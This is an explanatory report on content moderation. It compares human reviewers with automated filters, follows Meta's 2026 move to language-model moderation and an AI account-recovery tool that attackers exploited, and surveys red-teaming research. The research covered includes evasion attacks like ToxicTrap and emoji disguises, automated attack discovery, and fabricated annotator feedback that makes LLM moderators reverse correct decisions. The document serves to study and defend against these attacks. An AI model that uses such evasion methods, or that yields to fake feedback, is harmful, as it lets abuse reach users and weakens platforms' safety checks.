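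Each decision a reviewer makes can lead to many more removals, because software then looks for identical or similar posts, as Guy Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 abusive pictures in a week and software finds and removes 50 copies of each. Software then makes 50,000 of the 51,000 removals, or 98%. But if half the reviewers stay at home and the rest confirm only 500 pictures, total removals also fall by half. A platform that automates most of its removals could therefore still lose much of its enforcement if it lost its reviewers.

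Reviewers also correct the software's mistakes. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), they clear millions of videos every quarter that its systems have flagged. They hear appeals from people whose posts the software removed, and they label the random samples that show how much abuse it missed.

### Finding the first example

Suppose a new scam makes up one in every 10,000 posts, and reviewers look for unfamiliar abuse by checking posts at random. Each post has a 0.9999 chance of being something else, so the chance that n posts include no example of the scam is 0.9999^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers need to bring that figure down to 5%:

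n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

Checking 30,000 posts at 30 seconds each takes 250 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time reviewer. User reports or investigators may supply a pool in which the scam is 20 times as common, appearing in one in 500 posts instead of one in 10,000. If so, reviewers need to check only about 1,500 posts, which takes 12.5 hours.

If reviewers recognise the scam only half the time when they see it, they need to check twice as many posts. They may also dismiss a single case as a one-off. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, they would have to check about 63,000 random posts, or 3,150 from the richer pool.

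Staff cuts can help evaders by delaying the response to them. A team that checks 3,000 random posts a day needs ten days to check 30,000. If the company halves the team, the same work takes 20 days, and the response lag grows by up to ten days even if engineers can retrain the filter as fast as before.

Reviewing content from a pool with a higher rate of abuse, such as user reports, helps reviewers find new abuse only if the pool contains it. Users don't report scams they still believe, so a platform also needs to check some content at random, even though most of those checks find no abuse.

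### Sending uncertain posts to people

Most platforms use software to decide which posts human reviewers should see. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested how well this could work on Twitter. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, before the company was sold. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

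No tested classifier had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a newer language model, found much of the hate but also flagged many permitted tweets. The best older classifiers ranked tweets well, though, with about half of the hateful ones among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer finds about one hateful tweet in every 345 checked at random, compared with about one in every 22 from that top group.

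The other half of the hateful tweets were among the remaining 96.8%, where only about one in 670 was hateful. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to see a post if its writer disguises it well enough to move it out of the top group.

The same problem arises when a platform sends human reviewers the posts its model is least sure about. Suppose people review every post that the model classifies with less than 90% confidence. The model is 60% confident about a familiar scam with unusual wording, so a reviewer sees the post and removes it. A new scam reads like an ordinary advert, so the model rates it harmless with 99% confidence and the platform publishes it. Hiring more people to review the uncertain posts would not catch the new scam, because it is not among them.

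Models vary a lot in how often they are confidently wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave six general-purpose language models about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety tests. All six were overconfident. When people took over the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, but by very different amounts.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its average confidence on those items differed from its accuracy by 73 percentage points. OLMo-2-7B instead missed 54% of harmful items, and its confidence was least reliable on those. OLMo-2-7B's errors are more useful to an evader, because a harmful post that the model confidently labels harmless doesn't reach reviewers.

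Engineers can correct overconfidence with a simple adjustment, which cut the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 in Hu's tests. But the adjustment doesn't change which items the model is least sure about, so reviewers with time for half the posts would get the same half as before. The models tested were small and mostly old, and larger ones may do better. But the test items were fixed, whereas an evader would keep looking for wording that the model confidently accepts.

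Meta's language models already take apparently harmless posts out of review queues when their confidence is high, TechRound reports. This saves reviewers time, but the models could also take out a well-disguised abusive post. Meta can limit this risk by having people check a random sample of the posts the models take out. If the models take out 100,000 posts a day and people check 1% of them, reviewers will probably need no more than two days to find an example of any abuse that makes up one in 500 of those posts.

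### Accuracy and cost

People are still more accurate than models at some tasks, but they cost far more. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to find three kinds of video that some advertisers want to avoid: those about drugs, alcohol and tobacco; those about death, injury and war; and those for children. The table shows results for the reviewers and four of the models.

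| | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The gap in F1 scores understates how far the models would trail the reviewers on a real platform. More than half of the test videos belonged to a category that advertisers might avoid. The table's figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the other videos, compared with 2.4% for the reviewers. If only 15 of the 1,500 videos had been in such a category, the model would have wrongly flagged about 340 videos and the reviewers about 36.

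Combining the two would keep much of the reviewers' accuracy at a lower cost. In that example, the model would flag about 350 videos, including nearly all the risky ones. Having people check only those would cost about $230. Adding the model's $56 brings the total to roughly $285, instead of $974. The saving depends on high recall, since reviewers never see the videos the model misses.

Some of the models' mistakes came from taking words out of context. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two did the same with a lawn-care video called "grass dealer". The models generally did worse in languages other than English. But they correctly classified a clip of a fictional serial killer that the first reviewer had misclassified.

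The test probably favoured people, because the labels came from the reviewers' own decisions and a senior colleague checked only a sample of them. Levi and colleagues also work for Zefr, which sells this kind of classification to advertisers and combines human review with machine learning. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the accuracy gap may have narrowed or closed for ordinary videos. None of the videos came from someone adapting to the reviewers or the models.

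### Where people fall short

The most obvious limit on human review is volume. Even a team the size of Meta's has to leave almost all posts to software, so how it chooses which posts to review matters as much as how well it judges them.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each tweet and found only moderate agreement about where hate speech begins, though agreement was higher for the most extreme posts. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) describes an experiment in which two researchers reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and moderators removed only about half. The researchers chose the posts themselves, so some may have been within the rules. Having several people review each post independently reduces such errors but multiplies the cost.

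Reviewing can also harm the people who do it. Reviewers may spend whole shifts looking at violence and child abuse, and former moderators have sued Facebook, saying the job gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. This is one of the best arguments for automation, because a model that recognises another copy of a violent video, or a close variant, spares someone from watching it again.

Both people and models also moderate some languages less well than others. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets and people reviewed the top of the list. With the numbers of moderators that Twitter reported, it would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated at those staffing levels. German needed roughly 1,000 moderators to reach a high level of protection,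 while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Part of the reason is that a classifier that ranks posts badly wastes reviewers' time, so a language with a poor model needs more reviewers.

The researchers argue that companies could afford much more review than this. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. In English, the same reduction would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The researchers made cautious assumptions about how fast reviewers work, but their simulated users didn't react to the new system. If hateful users learned to disguise their posts, reviewers would have to go further down the list, and the cost would rise.

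Employing reviewers doesn't guarantee that they work on the most harmful posts. About 80% of the hateful tweets from the day studied were still online five months later. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, while the removal rate for scams was 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets. Twitter could evidently remove bad tweets in large numbers, so the researchers' conclusion that it gave hate speech too few resources is plausible.

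### When the reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook lost much of their human review capacity within days. Their figures for the next quarter are the closest thing to an experiment on what reviewers contribute, although the change was unplanned and had no control group.

With fewer people to check what its software flagged, YouTube let the software remove videos without human review. Removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to confirm would have left more harmful videos online. YouTube accepted lower accuracy as a result, particularly on violent extremism and child safety. To limit the effect on channels, it did not issue a strike, or formal penalty, for most videos that no person had reviewed.

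Facebook also relied more on software but kept people on the most sensitive material. Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that enforcement still fell in several categories. The table combines Facebook's figures, as first published, with YouTube figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

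| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **YouTube** | | |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| **Facebook, items acted on** | | |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
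| Suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| **Instagram, items acted on** | | |
| Suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. This is strong evidence that the software made more mistakes without people to check it. The 50% rate can't be applied to all removals, because fewer than 3% were appealed and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Reinstated videos made up 1.4% of removals, up from 0.7%, so the true error rate was at least 1.4%.

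Enforcement on Facebook and Instagram fell most clearly in categories where the company relied heavily on people. Rosen said this was partly because reviewers could not look at very graphic material at home with their families around them. Without reviewers' decisions, the software also had fewer new items to match. Action on hate speech rose because Facebook had just extended its automated detection to more languages. When some reviewers returned, action on child nudity and exploitation on Facebook rose to 12.4 million items in the third quarter, and action on violent content recovered to 19.2 million, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

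Not all of these changes were due to the missing reviewers. The number of suicide and self-injury items Facebook acted on had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, which was mostly over before reviewers were sent home. Users also spent more time online during lockdowns and posted about different things. Action on child exploitation rose on Facebook but halved on Instagram, a difference that the loss of reviewers alone can't explain.

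The figures are even less useful for measuring evasion, because they cover only what the companies removed and not what they missed. Prevalence estimates would have been more informative, but Facebook could not produce them for nudity or violent content that quarter because it had assigned its remaining reviewers to removing harmful posts. It also stopped offering most appeals. Facebook therefore lost two ways of finding its software's mistakes while it was relying more on that software.

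YouTube began bringing more reviewers back in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said machines could not be as precise as people, and that reviewers were needed for difficult decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. In the second quarter of 2022, two years after the peak, YouTube removed far fewer videos, 4.4 million, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. Software had still found 93% of them first, almost the same share as in 2020.

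### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it planned to introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for review (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied Meta with moderators. Meta said people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts.

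The announcement reversed part of what the company had said in 2020. Rosen argued then that automation needed people to keep it up to date when users constantly changed how they expressed things. Meta now listed scams and drug sales, where adversaries constantly change tactics, among the work better suited to technology. Both views have some merit, because engineers can quickly change a language model's instructions, but only after someone has noticed the new tactic.

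Meta's early tests offer some support for the new approach. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and one system cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. But Meta chose which results to publish, and it doesn't say how long the gains lasted once scammers had time to react.

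By June, language models handled half of the Meta review requests that had previously gone to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta was aiming for 90% by the end of the year for certain types of content. Both figures are shares of review tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) presents the target as a share of staff. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast and couldn't adequately measure the models' performance, which Meta denied.

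The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, and there will be fewer new decisions to learn from as reviewers leave. If Meta then trains new models on the decisions of old ones, disguised posts that the old models wrongly allowed will be labelled "permitted" in the new training data. A small team of expert labellers could prevent this if the sample they review includes posts the models allowed with high confidence.

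### Wrongful bans and Meta's reply

The complaints that followed were mostly about wrongful removals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells several cases the New York Times reported in July. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta accused them of fraud and deception. A week later, Meta rejected their appeal and told them they could not request another. More than 60,000 people have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let a person hear appeals.

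Athenia Rodney, who has run a community group in New York for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Her case shows how evasion can lead to wrongful bans, since someone who hijacks a trusted account to get past a filter leaves its owner to take the blame. A reviewer with time to look at the account's history might have noticed the sudden change.

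Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases don't prove that the new models are at fault. Losing people who hear appeals could still make such mistakes harder to correct, whichever system made them.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half their staff, and that the AI systems often removed permitted posts because they missed nuance, particularly outside English. One called the result "really a mess" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The monthly rate of recorded takedowns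 rose about sixfold, but part of the rise may be due to the group becoming better known, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

Meta replied that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Even if that is right, total mistakes could rise, because Meta may use the models for many more decisions. Suppose people judge a million posts and make 100,000 mistakes. The models would make 87,000 on the same posts, but 174,000 if Meta had them judge two million. Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. The models may also do worse in some languages than the average suggests, and Meta didn't say in its statement how it determined which decisions were mistakes.

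Neither side has published much about evasion, where average accuracy can mislead in another way. Suppose 100 reviewers each receive one copy of a new scam. If 30 of them recognise it, the platform can block those copies and has 30 warnings about the scam. A single model will tend to treat all 100 copies alike, so if it fails to recognise the scam, every copy gets through and nobody learns of it, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers on ordinary posts. Once engineers have corrected the model, however, it can block every copy at once. Replacing many reviewers with one model therefore makes it more important to keep some people who look for what the model misses.

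### The support assistant that gave away accounts

Meta's March announcement also introduced an AI support assistant that could carry out requests such as resetting a password. Within weeks, attackers were taking over Instagram accounts through an AI recovery tool meant for locked-out users. They asked for help with someone else's account and gave their own email address, and the tool sent the reset link there.

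Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 users had lost control of their accounts (Muncaster, 2026, *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*). Constantin gives a higher figure of 34,000. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Based on those dates and Meta's count, attackers took over an average of about 460 accounts a day for more than six weeks. They could read private messages and post under the owner's name.

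Meta said that the assistant worked as intended, but that a bug in another part of the code meant the system didn't check whether the email address matched the one on the account. No classifier failed, so a more accurate model would not have made up for the missing check. Only accounts without two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, were vulnerable.

A human support agent might not have stopped the attack either. People also fall for false stories, and an agent could have sent the same links through the same faulty system. But staff who handled hundreds of these requests a day might have noticed the pattern before six weeks had passed. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

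## Does red-teaming keep filters working for longer?

Red-teaming means having people or models attack one's own system to find its failures before adversaries do. For example, before Meta launched its account-recovery tool, a tester could have asked it to send a reset link for someone else's Instagram account to a new email address. That one request would probably have exposed the missing check that attackers exploited for six weeks.

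In experiments, red-teaming made filters much harder to beat with the kinds of evasion the team had tried, but it helped much less against kinds nobody on the team had thought of.

### The cycle

Red-teaming a filter and repairing it usually takes five steps:

1. People or software write posts meant to fool the current model, and see its decisions.
2. People who didn't write the posts check that they are realistic and still break the rule.
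3. The team labels the successful posts with the rule they break and the kind of disguise they use.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the old data and the new examples.
5. The team tests the new model on old and new posts, then attacks it again.

The second step matters because anyone can get a post past a filter by taking out the abuse. A company that runs the steps once before launch learns how well its filter catches the disguises its team knew at the time. A standing programme repeats the steps and takes new ideas from investigators, reviewers and user reports.

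### Four rounds against a hate speech filter

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran this cycle four times. They started with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and trained it on about 469,000 posts from 11 existing collections. Twenty trained annotators then tried to fool it by writing either hateful text that it would allow or permitted text that it would flag. Each round produced about 10,000 labelled entries. The researchers repeated some of these entries up to 100 times in the training data, which kept the older posts from outweighing them.

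From the second round on, half of the entries were near-copies of others, changed just enough to reverse the correct label. For example, an annotator might redirect an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. In the last two rounds, annotators based their entries on hateful material they found online.

The table shows how often each model misclassified the text written to fool it, and its F1 scores on test entries from the first and last rounds.

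| Model | Added to its training data | Error rate under attack | F1, round 1 text | F1, round 4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | | 54.7% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Second | Round 1 | 34.3% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Third | Round 2 | 27.8% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | Round 3 | 27.7% | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The error rate halved even though the annotators were becoming more skilled. On HateCheck, the models' accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, compared with 77% for Perspective. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses for the second round that were similar to the ones it tests.

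The first retraining doubled the model's score on text from round 1 but didn't improve its score on text from round 4, because the model had mostly learned the tricks used in round 1. The second retraining, which included the near-copies, helped much more. The third added only about one point. Better attackers can't explain the smaller gain, because every model was tested on the same entries.

The models also learned the habits of the people attacking them. When the researchers tested a model on text by annotators who had not written any of its training data, its performance dropped substantially. Some annotators had also reused one sentence pattern with different group names, until the researchers banned this. A company that always uses the same red team may therefore get a filter that works better against that team than against other attackers.

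### A disguise the team had not tried

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, continued from those four rounds with a model trained on all the data so far. It handled text well but had seen few emoji, so they asked ten annotators to fool it with posts containing emoji. Abusers were already using emoji in this way, and racist use was widespread after England lost the final of the Euro 2020 football championship. The researchers also studied real examples from Twitter.

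The model got more than 60% of the new posts wrong, a higher error rate than the first model had in the earlier experiment, before any red-teaming. In a separate set of simple tests, the same model recognised hate only 33% of the time when an emoji replaced the name of the group, and Perspective recognised it 14% of the time.

The filter improved quickly once someone had thought of attacking it with emoji. After a week of attacks and one round of retraining on about 2,000 examples, the error rate fell by 24 percentage points. The next round lowered it by only one more point. The F1 score on emoji posts rose from 0.49 to 0.77 and then stayed about the same, while the score on posts without emoji fell only from 0.85 to 0.84.

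These results suggest that a red team should spend a short time on each of many kinds of disguise. With a budget of 6,000 examples, a team could run one round each on emoji, sound-alike spellings and coded phrases, instead of running three rounds on emoji and gaining almost nothing from the last two. Choosing which kinds to cover is difficult, but investigators who watch what abusers are doing can help.

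### Attacks written by software

Software can produce far more attacks than a team of annotators can. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, an attack developed at Amazon. It finds the words that contribute most to a comment's toxicity score, then replaces them with synonyms or alters their letters until the filter accepts the comment. The researchers tested ToxicTrap on three filters based on BERT or a smaller version of it, then retrained each filter on successful attacks.

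| Filter | Attack success before retraining | After retraining | Average tests per attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | 48 and 104 |
| Wikipedia comments, by kind of toxicity | 98.8% | 71.7% | 49 and 91 |
| Offensive and hateful tweets | 72.2% | 11.2% | 48 and 75 |

Adversarial training helped all three filters, but the attack still beat both Wikipedia filters most of the time. The training also roughly doubled the number of tests the attacker needed on those two, which matters if a platform limits how often each account can try.

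The true success rates are probably lower, because software rather than people checked whether the attacks preserved the meaning of the text. In two of the examples Bespalov and colleagues print, one version of the attack replaced the abusive word with a harmless one. Training on such examples would teach a filter to flag harmless posts, so people need to check the examples first.

The researchers also trained the tweet filter on five other attacks and then tested it against ToxicTrap, which it had never seen. Only 6–8% of attempts succeeded. But the five attacks, like ToxicTrap, worked by swapping synonyms or altering letters, so the filter had already learned to resist that kind of change. The emoji attack used a kind of change that was new to its target.

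### Can software find new kinds of evasion?

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatic methods do more than produce variants of known attacks. They used comments covering five categories of toxicity, including threats, insults and identity attacks. For each test, they left out one category and gave an attack method 25 toxic comments from the others. An attack counted as a discovery only if it fooled Perspective and belonged to the missing category.

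No method made a discovery in more than 6% of its attempts. A rewriting tool based on GPT-2, an early language model, fooled Perspective 35–49% of the time, but most of its output stayed within the categories it started from. Another method prompted Google's PaLM 2 to list kinds of toxicity and then rewrite a comment to fit one of them. It did best on three of the five categories, with success rates of 3.5–5%.

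These percentages are imprecise because they come from samples of 50 texts, so 5% is two or three attacks. PaLM 2 was also used to sort the texts into categories, with an accuracy of 76–86%. The test was easier than finding a truly new evasion, because the missing categories were well known and new only to the attack method. But the models of 2026 are far more capable than PaLM 2 and may generate more kinds of attack.

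A low rate of discovery may be acceptable when attempts take little effort to produce. For attacks on identity, the PaLM 2 method fooled Perspective 21.6% of the time and made a discovery 5% of the time. If it produced 10,000 attempts, software could discard the 7,840 that Perspective caught. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the remaining 2,160 would identify about 500 discoveries in 18 hours, though many would resemble one another. Software can therefore extend the search, but people still have to direct it and recognise what is new.

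### Judging several versions of a post

The filters in these experiments are old, and so is the method of retraining one model on one batch of attacks. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tried to make filters rely less on having seen a particular attack. Their system uses a language model to rewrite each post in several ways without changing its meaning. A detector scores every version, and the system averages the scores.

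Suppose a disguised post scores 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. Four rewrites that express the same meaning more plainly score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The average of all five is 0.68, so the system flags the post. To evade it, the writer needs a disguise that still lowers the scores after the post is rewritten.

The researchers tested this on Twitter rumours, using four attacks that changed letters, words, whole passages or a mixture. The table gives the success rates of the most effective attack and of TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues' attack, which rephrases text with a language model.

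| Defence | Most effective attack | TREPAT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 75% | 44% |
| BERT with ordinary adversarial training | 63% | 40% |
| BERT scoring several versions of each post | 32% | 23% |
| Five detectors scoring several versions | 20% | 15% |

The full system also weights the detectors' scores and trains on attacks. An attack left out of its training succeeded 13% of the time. The attack succeeded 16% of the time when the researchers instead used ordinary adversarial training with five detectors and several versions of each post. So the improvement over BERT alone seems to come mostly from running more detectors on more versions of each post, and less from the new training method.

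The attackers in this test knew how the detector worked, which makes the results more impressive. But a code word that the language model doesn't recognize would probably survive the rewriting. Scoring also takes a lot of computation. With ten rewrites and five detectors, the system makes 55 classifications for every post, in addition to generating the rewrites. Chai and colleagues consider this amount of computation practical, but a large platform might reserve the method for posts where mistakes matter most, such as ads.

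### How long a fix lasts

None of these experiments followed a repaired filter after release to see when real abusers got past it. The closest evidence is that Facebook's DEC system, which judges accounts by their connections, stayed effective for at least a month, while Google's update to Perspective didn't stop the next disguise researchers tried. How long a fix lasts seems to depend more on what information the filter uses than on how many attacks it has trained on.

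Lal and colleagues gave their successful attacks to the developers of Perspective, a working filter, for additional training. They don't report how the retrained model performed, or whether abusers were already using the same evasions.

A red team doesn't need to find every evasion first to be useful. In the earlier example of a platform that took 14 days to fix an evasion, each new one let an extra 105,000 posts through, and inventing one cost the adversary as much as 50,000 posts earned. Let q be the share of new evasions that the red team has already found and the platform has fixed. The adversary then loses money on average if

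(1 − q) × 105,000 < 50,000

The adversary's average gain is less than the cost once the red team finds more than about 52% of evasions first. If the red team found 60% first, the average gain would fall to 42,000 posts, even if the platform still took 14 days to fix the rest.

A company can estimate q from its own records. Each time a new evasion turns up in real posts, whether or not the filter blocks it, investigators can check whether the red team had already reported it. If the red team had reported only a small share of these evasions, it is practising on disguises that abusers don't use. A high share may not last, because adversaries whose first ideas fail will look for less obvious ones.

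### What retraining can break

Retraining can make a filter flag more harmless text as well as more harmful text. After the first round in *Learning from the Worst*, the new model flagged 91% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck but also 33% of the permitted ones, more than the model it replaced. Nearly two thirds of the entries in that round were hateful, which probably contributed. Later rounds included the near-copies with reversed labels, and the final model flagged only 7% of the permitted sentences. A team can therefore limit this side effect by collecting harmless text that resembles each successful attack.

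Two of the models that Kirk and colleagues retrained still misjudged more than half of the neutral sentences in their tests, such as a remark that a new manager belonged to a certain group. About half of the training examples in both projects were hateful, compared with about 0.3% of tweets in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues. A platform needs to measure precision on ordinary posts before using a retrained model to remove anything, as Meta does when it runs a new tool in logging mode.

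A filter can also get worse at catching undisguised abuse. When Bespalov and colleagues trained their tweet filter on five attacks, its average recall across three classes of ordinary tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.64. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many people attack the filter. Suppose recall for abusive tweets is the same as that average, and let s be the share of abusers who use an attack like ToxicTrap. The two versions then catch these shares of abuse:

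original filter: 0.71 × (1 − 0.72s)

retrained filter: 0.64 × (1 − 0.06s)

The retrained filter catches more than the original if s is above about 15%, but a platform where almost nobody tries to evade the filter would do better to keep the original. Training on ToxicTrap alone avoided the loss of recall but gave the filter less varied examples to learn from.

### Turning the programme against the platform

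A standing red-teaming programme relies on feedback from reviewers and users, which adversaries can fake. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes experiments in which fabricated feedback, written like an annotator's objection, made LLM moderators reverse correct decisions. The feedback could make models allow hate or flag harmless posts, and its influence persisted over several turns of conversation. The paper's defences reduced the problem but did not solve it.

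If a platform retrained on those reversed decisions, one false objection could affect many later posts, much like the false reports that spammers sent to Gmail. Platforms can reduce this risk by having trusted staff confirm a sample of corrections before adding any to the training data, and by giving less weight to reports from new accounts.

Published attacks can also help abusers. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that someone could study their models to learn what gets past a filter. They released the data and models anyway, arguing that they had revealed no new weaknesses and that the benefits outweighed a small risk. Jian and colleagues, who built the attack that rewrites posts for 12 rounds, plan to restrict their framework to researchers who agree to use it for defence. They also say they will withhold the raw posts, although their abstract promises the full benchmark data.

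A system that generates evasive posts needs more protection than the posts it produces. Many of the posts in a fixed collection will stop working once a platform trains its filter on them, but the system can generate new ones against the updated filter. Researchers can still publish the kinds of weakness they found and how often each attack succeeded, and give the working attacks to the affected companies.

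### Small platforms and other languages

The wages for a red team can be modest. Vidgen and colleagues paid their 20 annotators £16 an hour over four months. The annotators worked varying hours, but even full time, at about 160 hours a month each, they would have earned a total of around £205,000. The professional moderators who labelled the Chinese posts for Jian and colleagues earned about 2.45 yuan per post. If three moderators were paid that rate for each of the 5,002 posts, the labels cost about 37,000 yuan, or roughly $5,000.

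Expertise is harder to buy. The hate speech project needed software that could show annotators a model's decisions immediately, specialists who knew where to find real hate speech, and support for people who spent their days writing hateful content. A small forum is unlikely to have any of these. It can use the published data and models, and the emoji experiment suggests that 2,000 well-chosen examples of its own could fix a specific weakness. But evaders can practise on the same public models, and the forum may have nobody responsible for noticing when the examples are out of date.

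Other languages need their own red teams. The annotators in both hate speech projects wrote in English, and Kirk and colleagues warn that the meaning of emoji varies between cultures. Translating the English examples would miss wordplay and insults that exist only in another language. Fine-tuning on real posts from Chinese platforms did little to protect small models from attackers who kept rewriting their text, so collecting local data may not be enough. A company also needs people who know the language well enough to attack the filter and judge whether an ordinary reader would still understand the result.
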